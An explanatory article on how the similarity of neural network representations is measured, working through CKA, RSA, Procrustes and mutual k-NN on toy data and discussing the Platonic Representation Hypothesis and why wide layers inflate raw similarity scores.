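# How similar are the representations of models trained on different objectives? Similarity scores, their failures and what they can show

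## What is being compared when two models are said to share a representation?

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a stack of layers to produce an output. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which is its representation of the input and is passed to the next layer. Researchers have long asked whether networks with different designs, training data or training tasks form the same representations. They usually answer with a similarity score, a single number computed from two networks' activations on a shared set of inputs. What the score can mean depends on which activations and inputs are used to compute it.

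### Activations and the matrix they form

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a network as a chain of functions, called layers, each of which acts on the output of the one before. An input's representation at a given layer is the vector of that layer's activations, with one number for each of its d neurons. The representations of n inputs, stacked as rows, form a matrix with n rows and d columns. Each column contains one neuron's activations for all n inputs.

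Comparing two models requires choosing a layer from each and a way to get one vector per input. The second choice arises because a transformer, the design behind current language models, produces a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), not one for the whole text. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the paper that set off much of the present debate, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) averaged a language model's vectors over all the tokens of a caption. When they used only the last token's vector, they found no strong agreement with vision models. So what counts as "the model's representation" depends on a choice that can determine the result.

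### What the models trained to do

A training objective is the quantity a model is trained to optimise. In next-token prediction, the model sees the text so far and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the standard way to train a decoder-only language model. Masked-token prediction, as the survey *Large Language Models* (2024) defines it, hides some words in a passage and trains the model to fill them in from the words on both sides. Diffusion training for text also hides tokens. Masked models keep the hidden share fixed, but LLaDA, the model introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), was trained with a share drawn at random between none and all. LLaDA writes by starting from a fully hidden text and uncovering it in steps. Contrastive training teaches a model to tell pairs of inputs that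 belong together from pairs that do not. A matching pair may be two views of one scene or, as in OpenAI's model CLIP, an image and its caption. Classification trains a model to pick the right label from a fixed list, such as the object categories of the ImageNet photo collection.

"Trained on different objectives" can describe a small change or a very large one. Masked prediction and LLaDA's diffusion differ mostly in how much text they hide, whereas a classifier and a next-token predictor must produce almost entirely different kinds of output.

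### Why the numbers cannot be compared directly

The outputs of two classifiers are easy to compare because the third output of each refers to the same label, but the third neuron in a middle layer of one network has no such counterpart in another. Klabunde and colleagues note that researchers treat the order of neurons as arbitrary, since a network computes exactly the same thing if its neurons are shuffled and the next layer is rewired to match. The output also stays the same if a layer's activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that brought centred kernel alignment (CKA) into this field. Layers can also differ in width. Two sizes of the same text model, ModernBERT, use 768 and 1,024 neurons per layer, so their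 neurons cannot be paired one to one.

A made-up example with three inputs shows what survives all this.

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Model B, which is A turned by 90° | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 0) |
| Model C, with three neurons | (1, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0, 1) |

Models A and B differ in every coordinate, and C has one more coordinate than they do. Yet the relations among the inputs, measured by dot products (multiply matching coordinates and add up), are the same in all three models: 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.6 for dog and truck, and 0 for cat and truck.

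Kornblith and colleagues measure the similarity between every pair of inputs inside each network separately, then compare the two sets of similarities. If X is the n-by-d activation matrix, the product of X with its own transpose is an n-by-n table of dot products, called the similarity matrix (or kernel or Gram matrix). Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so networks of different widths produce tables of the same shape. Neuroscientists had already been comparing brain areas, and even species, in this way. The approach also works for models that take different kinds of input. Given photographs with captions, a vision model produces a table of how similar photographs i and j are, a language model does the same for captions i and j, and one can compare the tables entry by entry. Huh and colleagues define alignment as the similarity between two such similarity structures.

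Comparing representations by their similarity matrices ignores some of the differences between them. Rotating a representation leaves every dot product unchanged, and stretching it uniformly multiplies them all by one factor, which a score can divide out. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score should ignore these two changes but not every invertible linear change, even though the next layer could undo any of them. One reason is that a score that ignores all invertible linear changes gives the same value for every representation at least as wide as the number of inputs (provided the activations have full rank), and wide layers are common. Another is that training by gradient descent is sensitive to how far activations spread in each direction. In some cases, a score should not ignore even rotation. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark"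 to "bright", and a rotation makes that axis meaningless.

The similarity matrix also depends on which inputs are used. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) give the example of two vision models that may be very similar on pictures of raccoons but dissimilar on pictures of sunflowers. When they compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, the similarities varied between datasets, most of all for pairs in the middle of the similarity range. A claim that two models share a representation therefore means that the relations among particular inputs, at particular layers, agree to some degree when rotation and scale are disregarded.

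### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities" are "converging to a ...". A modality is a kind of input, such as text or images. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that sufficiently capable models recover the structure of the real things behind them.

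Huh and colleagues offer a proof, for an idealised case, of why the objective should not matter. Suppose the world is a sequence of discrete events, and each modality records every event one-to-one, without losing information. A contrastive learner is trained to classify whether two observations occurred close together in time or come from unrelated moments. The optimal learner arranges its vectors so that the dot product of observations a and b equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)). This is their pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Since one-to-one recording preserves these probabilities, a learner trained only on images and a learner trained only on text end up with the same similarity matrix.

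The proof covers contrastive learners in a world without information loss. The argument for objectives in general is looser. Huh and colleagues reason that few representations serve many tasks at once, that next-token prediction and masked reconstruction amount to many tasks, and that larger models come closer to the best available solution. They expect large models with different objectives to reach similar solutions, provided that those objectives "share similar minimizers", meaning that the same representation is best for both. Whether this is true of next-token prediction and classification is an empirical question, and the part of the hypothesis about objectives depends on the answer.

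*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds that the claim is stronger than the evidence. If two learners reach the same similarity matrix, every distance between inputs is the same for both. Huh and colleagues measured how many nearest neighbours two models have in common. This is a much weaker requirement, because two models can have the same ten captions or images closest to a given one even if all the distances differ. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that the literature has left open what is supposed to converge.

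Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models by the overlap between their lists of ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means the two models shared fewer than two of the ten neighbours on average. They left open whether this indicates strong alignment, with noise accounting for the rest, or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

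### Above chance, rising, and high

A claim like "language and vision models align" can mean that the similarity between their representations is above chance, that it rises as models become more capable, or that it is high.

It is easiest to establish that two models are more similar than chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a similarity score can't be interpreted without knowing what unrelated representations would score. They estimate this by shuffling the pairs, so that caption i no longer goes with image i, and recomputing the score. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, chance overlap is about 0.01, so an overlap of 0.16 is roughly sixteen times chance. This shows that the models' representations are related, but not how much of each representation the relation covers.

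Huh and colleagues' main evidence for convergence is that language models that predict text better share more neighbours with a vision model. Convergence requires such a rise, but a rise doesn't show that the representations will become very similar, since a score could double from 0.08 to 0.16 and then level off. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score has levelled off for recent language models. A rise can also be an artefact, because capable models tend to be wide and deep, and Gröger and colleagues show that wider and deeper networks tend to get higher raw scores even when their representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, the rise in neighbour overlap remained and the rise in CKA largely vanished, though Shi and colleagues think the correction may have removed a real trend in CKA.

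The hardest question to settle is whether similarity is high, because, as Gröger and colleagues concede, representational similarity has no ground-truth scale. Koepke and colleagues still judge how high it is. They argue that identical representations would have the same neighbours however finely one looked. When models share about 1% of their neighbours in a collection of 15 million images, which is far above chance, they therefore call it "partial coarse agreement, not convergence". One way to work without a ground-truth scale is to measure how far a score is from the one that two models of the same kind reach on the same test.

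None of the three claims implies the others. Two training runs of one small, weak model might match closely even if alignment does not rise with capability. Two unrelated wide networks compared on few inputs can have a high raw CKA purely by chance. The 2024 data on language and vision supported the claims that alignment is above chance and that it rises. The hypothesis, read as a statement about where models end up, also requires alignment to become high, and the data did not show whether it does. Koepke and colleagues complain that later work usually cites the hypothesis in its broad form without mentioning the experiment's narrow conditions.

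### A different objective or different data

The hypothesis covers differences in objective, data and modality, and the image-text experiments vary all three together. Shi and colleagues list what can differ between two training runs: the data distribution, the amount of data, the class of model, the objective and the training procedure. A language model such as LLaMA and a vision model such as DINOv2 differ in at least the data, the objective and the model class. Close agreement between them would suggest that none of these differences matters much, but a low score would not show whether the different objectives caused the gap or whether the captions lack much of what is in the pictures.

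CLIP shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a model's objective from the effect of its training data. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP agreed more closely with language models than the other vision models they tested did, and that its agreement fell after further training on ImageNet classification. Either the objective or the data could explain these results. CLIP was trained to match images to captions, so its training data contained language, and the further training changed the objective and replaced the captions with labels.

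Comparing vision models with one another removes the difference in modality but does not necessarily isolate the objective. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models, and 60 of these were networks of two standard designs trained contrastively on various real and synthetic image datasets, so most of the sample differs in training data but not in type of objective. The other models include classifiers, masked autoencoders (which reconstruct hidden parts of an image) and CLIP, but their training images differ along with their objectives. Ciernik and colleagues warn of the same problem in their own 64 models, where objective, data, architecture and size are often correlated.

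Isolating the effect of the objective requires two models with the same architecture and training data, and a measure of how much two runs differ when the objective stays the same. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, came close to this design. They continued training a French version of ModernBERT on biomedical text in two runs. One used masked prediction throughout, and the other switched to next-token prediction for a long stretch before returning to masked prediction. Only the loss and the attention mask (which words each position may draw on) differed. As a control, they trained two masked-prediction models that differed only in the random seed. Measured as 1 minus CKA, the models with different objectives ended up about 56.5% apart, and the models with different seeds 49.7% apart, so chance variation in training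 could account for most of the first figure. In the lowest eight layers, however, switching the objective changed the representation more than nine times as much as changing the seed did. Because both runs started from the same pretrained model and finished on masked prediction, the experiment measures what remains after a temporary switch, not the distance between models trained on different objectives from the start.

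## How do CKA, RSA, Procrustes and mutual k-NN arrive at a number?

The 56.5% gap between the two biomedical language models is 1 minus a CKA value, and the 0.16 overlap between language and vision models is a mutual k-NN value. Both calculations start from two matrices of activations for the same n inputs, but they keep different information from them. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) divides existing methods into two broad groups, those that learn an explicit mapping from one network's neurons to the other's and those that compare input-by-input similarity matrices. Procrustes is a mapping method. CKA and RSA compare similarity matrices, and mutual k-NN compares lists of neighbours taken from those matrices.

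A toy case with four inputs and one neuron per model is small enough to work through all of them by hand.

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Cat is next to dog in both models, but horse is closer to dog in model A and right beside truck in model B.

### CKA: the angle between two similarity matrices

Let X and Y be the activation matrices of the two models, with one row per input. Linear CKA takes four steps:

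1. Subtract from each neuron's activations their mean over the n inputs.
2. Compute the two similarity matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, whose entries are dot products between inputs.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the products.
4. Divide by the size of K and the size of L, where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (its Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖F).

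In symbols, CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖F ‖L‖F).

In the toy case the mean is 3 in both models, so the centred values are −3, −2, 0, 5 for model A and −3, −2, 2, 3 for model B. The entry for cat and truck is −15 in A's matrix and −9 in B's. The sixteen products of matching entries add up to 784, and the two matrices have sizes 38 and 26, so CKA is 784 / (38 × 26), or 0.79.

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is written as a list of n² numbers. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes it as essentially the angle between two Gram matrices. In the toy case the angle is about 37 degrees. A CKA of 1 means that one matrix is an exact multiple of the other.

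There is a shortcut, which Kornblith and colleagues derive. The sum in step 3 equals ‖YᵀX‖F², the sum of squared dot products between every neuron of one model and every neuron of the other. Linear CKA can therefore also be written as

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖F² / (‖XᵀX‖F ‖YᵀY‖F).

This saves a lot of memory when there are many more inputs than neurons, because the matrices have one row per neuron instead of one per input. It also means we get the same number whether we compare how the two models relate inputs or how their neurons vary together.

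The general version of CKA replaces the dot product with any kernel, a function that returns a similarity for two inputs. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H is the matrix that subtracts row and column means. With dot products as the kernel, this reduces to the formula above. The other common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar.

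Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs and tried 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. In the toy case, these settings give RBF CKA values of 0.93, 0.78 and 0.72. The narrowest bandwidth gives the highest value because, as σ shrinks, each input ends up similar only to itself in both models, so the two matrices become the same whatever the models learned. The toy case exaggerates this effect because it has only four inputs. On real networks, Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most experiments, and they used the linear kernel by default.

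Two papers that report "linear CKA" may have computed different things. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) replaced the standard HSIC formula with an unbiased estimate, which leaves out each input's similarity with itself, and averaged it over batches of 256 images. Unlike the standard formula's, this estimate's expected value does not depend on the batch size. CKA computed this way can fall slightly below 0, as Gröger and colleagues note, so only standard CKA always lies between 0 and 1.

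### RSA: the rank order of distances

Representational similarity analysis is the neuroscientists' method for comparing similarity matrices. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes it as two nested choices. An inner function measures how similar or different two inputs are within one model, and an outer function compares the resulting lists across models. In the version that Gröger and colleagues use, the inner function is a distance and the outer function is Spearman's rank correlation:

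RSA = corr(rank(distances in A), rank(distances in B)).

Each list has n(n − 1)/2 entries, one per pair of inputs. Four inputs make six pairs, and 1,024 inputs make 523,776.

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dog–horse | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Cat–horse | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Horse–truck | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dog–truck | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
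| Cat–truck | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Tied distances each get the average of their ranks. The correlation between the two columns of ranks is 0.71. It is below 1 mostly because horse and truck are the fourth closest pair in model A but tied for closest in model B.

The result depends on the outer function. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the distances themselves gives 0.55 for the same data. The result also depends on the inner function, for which researchers use Euclidean, cosine or correlation distance.

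RSA and CKA are closely related. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) treats both as measures of the similarity between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* notes that a centred form of RSA is equivalent to CKA. Rank-based RSA is less closely related to CKA because it keeps only the order of the distances, not their size.

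### Procrustes: what is left after the best rotation

The orthogonal Procrustes method tries to lay one representation on top of the other. It looks for the rotation Q (reflections are allowed too) that brings X as close as possible to Y:

d² = min over Q of ‖Y − XQ‖F², subject to QᵀQ = I.

No trial and error is necessary. As Kornblith and colleagues show in an appendix, one decomposes XᵀY into UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, and the best rotation is UVᵀ. The remaining mismatch is

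d² = ‖X‖F² + ‖Y‖F² − 2‖XᵀY‖*,

where ‖·‖* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. If one model has fewer neurons, extra columns of zeros make up the difference without changing any distance between its inputs.

As it stands, d² grows with the scale of the activations. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first centre each matrix and divide it by its Frobenius norm. After that the squared distance lies between 0 (a perfect fit) and 2. The matching similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, is

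Procrustes similarity = 1 − d²/2 = ‖XᵀY‖* / (‖X‖F ‖Y‖F), with X and Y centred.

With a single neuron, Procrustes can only leave the values unchanged or flip their signs, and flipping makes the fit worse here. The product XᵀY is 28 and the two norms are √38 and √26, so the similarity is 28 / 31.4, or 0.89, and the squared distance is 0.22.

Gröger and colleagues instead compute similarity as 1 − d/‖Y‖F, where d is the unsquared Procrustes distance between the centred matrices, which are not first scaled to the same size. On the toy data this gives 0.45 if Y is model B and 0.54 if Y is model A. The "Procrustes similarity" of one pair of models can therefore be 0.89, 0.54 or 0.45, so a value is hard to interpret without the formula.

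The numerator of the Procrustes formula is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, and the numerator of linear CKA is the sum of their squares. If the singular values are 0.9 and 0.1, the smaller one contributes 10% of the Procrustes sum but only about 1% of the CKA sum, so CKA depends much more on a representation's dominant directions.

The two groups of measures are also more closely related than they look. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) uses the fact that the Procrustes distance between normalised representations equals the Bures distance, which can be calculated from the two similarity matrices alone. Finding the best rotation of the neurons therefore gives the same number as comparing the similarity matrices in this way.

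### Mutual k-NN: shared neighbours

For each input, mutual k-NN lists the k closest other inputs in model A and the k closest in model B, counts how many appear on both lists, and divides by k. The score is the average over all inputs:

mutual k-NN = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k,

where S_A(i) is the set of input i's k nearest neighbours in model A.

With k = 1 in the toy case, cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbour in both models, and truck's nearest neighbour is horse in both. Horse's nearest neighbour is dog in model A but truck in model B. Three of the four inputs keep their neighbour, so the score is 0.75. With k = 2 it rises to 0.88, and with k = 3 it must be 1, because each input has only three possible neighbours. A report of a mutual k-NN score therefore needs to state both k and the size of the gallery (the set of inputs searched for neighbours).

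The highest score that Huh and colleagues found, 0.16 at k = 10, means that the two models share an average of 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours. The average doesn't show how this overlap is spread across inputs. A score of 0.16 could arise if nearly all of the 1,024 inputs had one or two shared neighbours, or if 16% of them had all ten in common and the rest had none.

Mutual k-NN ignores the order of the neighbours, so the lists {a, b, c} and {c, a, b} match perfectly. "Mutual" refers to neighbours that the two models have in common. The word is a little misleading, because i need not be among j's neighbours when j is among i's. A separate score, cycle k-NN, counts an input i as consistent if one of its neighbours j in one model has i among its own neighbours in the other model.

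Huh and colleagues' paper describes mutual k-NN inconsistently. The formula in its appendix divides the number of shared neighbours by k, but a table of metrics calls the score "intersection over union". Intersection over union, also called Jaccard similarity, divides by the number of distinct inputs across both lists. If two lists of ten share two inputs, they contain 18 distinct inputs, so the formula gives 0.2 and intersection over union gives 2/18, or 0.11. The two scores are equal only when the lists share no inputs or all of them. An average overlap of 0.16 corresponds to an average intersection over union of anywhere from 0.09, if the shared neighbours are spread evenly, to 0.16, if some inputs have identical lists and the rest share no neighbours. *ReSi* includes the Jaccard version as a measure, so both are in use.

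Huh and colleagues chose mutual k-NN after trying CKA, which showed a very weak trend of alignment, even between models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose because it counts every pair of inputs, and that it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The argument is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the weak CKA result, so their choice of score was not independent of the evidence they then drew from it.

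*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* also defines a score between CKA and mutual k-NN, called centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA). It is CKA with the sum restricted to pairs that are neighbours in both models. CKNNA becomes CKA when k covers the whole gallery, and mutual k-NN when all neighbours are treated as equally similar.

### Which changes leave a score the same

In their survey, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues call a score invariant to a group of changes, such as all rotations, if applying any of them to either representation leaves the score unchanged. The score then can't distinguish two representations that differ only by such a change, so choosing invariances means deciding which differences to ignore.

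The four scores agree on the basics. None of them changes under rotation. Uniform scaling drops out of linear CKA and Procrustes through the division by size, and it doesn't affect the order of distances, which is all that RSA and mutual k-NN use. There are some exceptions:

- RBF CKA is invariant to scaling only if σ is tied to the data, for example through the median distance. With a fixed σ, stretching one model changes the score.
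- RSA with correlation distance is not invariant to rotation. This distance subtracts each input's average activation over neurons, and a rotation changes that average.
- Huh and colleagues cap unusually large activations, those above the 95th percentile, before computing neighbours. Capping acts on individual neurons, so a rotated copy of a model need not get exactly the same score from the whole procedure, although mutual k-NN itself ignores rotation.

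Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, gives a score that stays the same under any invertible linear map of either model's activations, including maps that stretch some directions and squeeze others. It finds one weighted sum of neurons in each model so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, repeats this for further sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) does the same after discarding the directions in which each model's activations vary least.

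| Score | What it depends on | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Sizes of all pairwise dot products | Same | Same | Can change |
| RBF CKA | Sizes of pairwise distances, mostly the short ones | Same | Same if σ follows the median distance | Can change |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | Rank order of all pairwise distances | Same | Same | Can change |
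| Procrustes (normalised) | Positions of all inputs after the best rotation | Same | Same | Can change |
| Mutual k-NN | Which inputs are nearest to which | Same | Same | Can change |
| CCA | Which patterns over the inputs the neurons can produce in combination | Same | Same | Same |
| SVCCA | As CCA, for the directions it keeps | Same | Same | Same only if it keeps the same directions |

The last column is the basis of Kornblith and colleagues' objection to using scores like CCA on wide layers. Their proof takes two representations X and Y, each with n inputs and d neurons, where d is at least n and both matrices have full rank (no input's vector is a weighted sum of the others). We can add d − n rows to each so that they become invertible square matrices X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. An invertible linear map therefore turns X into Y exactly, whatever the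 two models learned, so CCA scores them as identical.

Intuitively, a linear map can move every input to any position when there are at least as many neurons as inputs. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some networks have layers with more neurons than training examples, so a meaningful comparison would need more data than training did. Comparisons of language and vision models often have at least as many neurons as inputs. When Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' experiment with 1,024 pairs, there were between 0.19 and 8 neurons per input.

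A score that ignores both rotation and the scale of each neuron also ignores every invertible linear map, because any such map amounts to a rotation, then a stretch along each axis, then another rotation. Standardising every neuron before computing CKA makes the score insensitive to the neurons' scales but sensitive to rotation.

Kornblith and colleagues also argue that how much activations vary along a direction is informative. They found that networks trained from different random starting weights have similar large principal components (the directions in which activations vary most). A score that doesn't change under any invertible linear map can't distinguish two networks that match only in those components from two that match only in the smallest ones.

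To test the scores, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another and counted a success if the two were at the same depth. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time. CCA succeeded 1.4% or 10.6% of the time, depending on whether the squared correlations or the correlations themselves were averaged, and SVCCA reached at most 15.1%. RBF CKA matched linear CKA at the two wider bandwidths but fell to 80.6% at the narrowest.

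The result did not carry over to transformers. On ten translation models, each with twelve sublayers, every score did reasonably well, and CCA with squared correlations beat linear CKA at three of the four points tested within a sublayer (95.2% against 73.6% at one of them). So the case for CKA rests more on the argument about invariance than on its results in this test. The test also checks only whether a score ranks the right layer first, so a score could pass whether it gives matching layers a similarity of 0.9 or 0.3.

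### Why a CKA of 0.8 is not comparable with an overlap of 0.8

For one pair of models, the toy case gives 0.79 for linear CKA, 0.71 for RSA, 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.75 for mutual k-NN. With one neuron per model, Procrustes similarity is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation between the two rows of the table, 0.89, and linear CKA is its square, 0.79. These two scores contain the same information here and differ only because of their formulas, so the higher Procrustes score doesn't show that the models are most similar in whatever Procrustes measures.

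RSA and mutual k-NN differ in substance from CKA and Procrustes, as we can see by moving only model A's truck along the line.

| Position of truck in model A | Linear CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Mutual k-NN (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Moving the truck from 8 to 80 makes it an extreme outlier. CKA and Procrustes fall sharply because they depend on the size of every distance. RSA stays the same because the six distances stay in the same order. Moving the truck from 8 to 5.5 puts horse and truck closer together than cat and horse, which changes the order and raises RSA to 0.88. Mutual k-NN stays at 0.75 in both cases because no input's nearest neighbour changes.

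Each of these results can be appropriate, depending on which differences matter. If it matters that a model treats trucks as very different from animals, a score that doesn't reflect the move to 80 is too lenient. If only the grouping of similar things matters, CKA is lowered by an irrelevant difference. A score of 1 on mutual k-NN also requires less agreement than a score of 1 on linear CKA, and the score that unrelated models reach by chance depends on the measure.

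Gröger and colleagues likewise point out that the raw magnitudes of CKA and mutual k-NN can't be compared in the language and vision results, because the two scores have different invariances. They compare trends instead, checking separately how closely each score tracks the language models' capability.

Different scores agree more closely on rankings than on values. When Huh and colleagues computed a range of scores on their 78 vision models, most of the scores ranked the model pairs in a very similar order. It is therefore reasonable to check whether a claim such as "these two models are more alike than those two" holds under several scores. But a CKA of 0.5 can't be compared directly with a neighbour overlap of 0.16. For language and vision models, though, Huh and colleagues found that the apparent alignment varied with the choice of score.

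## Why can unrelated representations score well above zero?

Two independent tables of random numbers can have a linear CKA of 0.59 if they have the dimensions of a typical comparison between a vision model and a language model, such as 1,024 inputs and layers of 768 and 4,096 neurons. A raw score therefore reflects both the similarity between the two models and the similarity that any two tables of that shape would have. Gröger and colleagues attribute this inflation to the width of the layers and the number of layer pairs that researchers search for the best match.

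### Why wide layers raise CKA

Suppose that two models assign every input random activations, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One model has dx neurons and the other has dy. We can estimate each part of the CKA formula, where K and L are again the two similarity matrices:

1. A diagonal entry of K is the dot product of an input with itself. It is a sum of dx squares, so it is about dx.
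2. An off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two different inputs. Its positive and negative terms mostly cancel, which leaves an average of 0 and a typical size of √dx.
3. K has n diagonal entries and about n² others, so its squared size is about n·dx² + n²·dx, or n·dx(n + dx). The same holds for L with dy.
4. When we multiply K and L entry by entry, the off-diagonal products are negative as often as positive and cancel. The diagonal products are all positive and add up to about n·dx·dy.

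Dividing the last quantity by the two sizes gives

CKA ≈ n·dx·dy / √(n·dx(n + dx) · n·dy(n + dy)) = √(dx·dy) / √((n + dx)(n + dy)).

For n = 1,024 and widths of 768 and 4,096, this is √(768/1,792 × 4,096/5,120), or about 0.59. Centring the activations barely changes the result.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) give the same formula in a slightly different form in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. The effect was known before CKA was used on neural networks. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, a statistic from the 1970s. Smilde and colleagues published almost the same approximation for the RV coefficient in 2008.

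The baseline falls as the number of inputs grows, but slowly:

| Inputs | Expected CKA of unrelated random data, widths 768 and 4,096 |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.84 |
| 1,024 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 |

The values at the top of the table are high because, when there are many more neurons than inputs, random points all end up nearly the same distance from one another, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron but in more dimensions. Any two such shapes with the same number of corners match after rotation and scaling, so a similarity score that ignores rotation and scale will be close to its maximum.

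Width also inflates the score when two models share some signal. Gröger and colleagues prove this for the case where each model's activations mix a shared random signal with private noise. If the correlation between matching neurons is ρ, the true CKA is ρ², but for a fixed number of inputs the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider. Applying the four steps above to this case, with n inputs and both layers of width d, gives a measured CKA of about (d + nρ²)/(d + n). With 1,024 inputs, a true CKA of 0.25 is measured as 0.57 at a width of 768 and as 0.85 at a width of 4,096.

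Real representations have lower baselines than these because the formula assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. In trained networks a few directions usually carry most of the variance. Chun and colleagues measure this with the participation ratio, which takes the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along a representation's principal directions and computes

effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

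Ten directions of equal variance give an effective dimension of 10. A hundred directions give only about 4 if one has a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1.

The effective dimension determines the baseline. If we average linear CKA over every possible way of pairing one model's inputs with the other's, the result is exactly √(Pₓ·Pᵧ)/(n − 1), where Pₓ and Pᵧ are the effective dimensions measured on the n inputs. This holds for any data, random or not. For the random tables above, Pₓ and Pᵧ are about 439 and 819, which again gives 0.59. Two layers of the same widths with an effective dimension of 50 each would have a baseline of 0.05. The formula for random matrices can therefore overstate the baseline by a factor of ten or more, and the correct baseline differs between pairs of models.

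### Removing the diagonal

In the calculation for random data, the entire numerator came from the diagonal. Every input resembles itself in both models, and standard CKA counts this as agreement. Chun and colleagues separate the sum into pairs of different inputs and pairs that match an input with itself. They show that the second part shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but it can dominate when n is small.

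Debiased CKA, the unbiased estimate that Nguyen and colleagues used, leaves the diagonal out. On their batches of 256 images, the standard formula would be nearly useless for wide layers. Ordinary centring would put non-zero values back on the diagonal, so the procedure has to centre differently:

1. Set the diagonals of K and L to 0.
2. From each off-diagonal entry, subtract its row's sum and its column's sum, both divided by n − 2. Then add the sum of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Leave the diagonal at 0.
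3. Multiply the two matrices entry by entry, add up the products and divide by n(n − 3).
4. Normalise as in standard CKA.

To test this, Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 features with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 features. Standard CKA rose with the number of features (the formula above predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71), while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

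They then compared two image classifiers with brain scans of people looking at 720 photographs. Standard CKA was only slightly higher when the photographs were correctly paired with the brain responses than when the pairing was shuffled, and in some brain regions the two scores were nearly identical. Most of the score therefore didn't depend on the classifier and the person seeing the same pictures. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled pairings and, in the early visual areas, small but positive for correct ones. In those areas it was highest for the classifiers' early layers, which is consistent with previous research.

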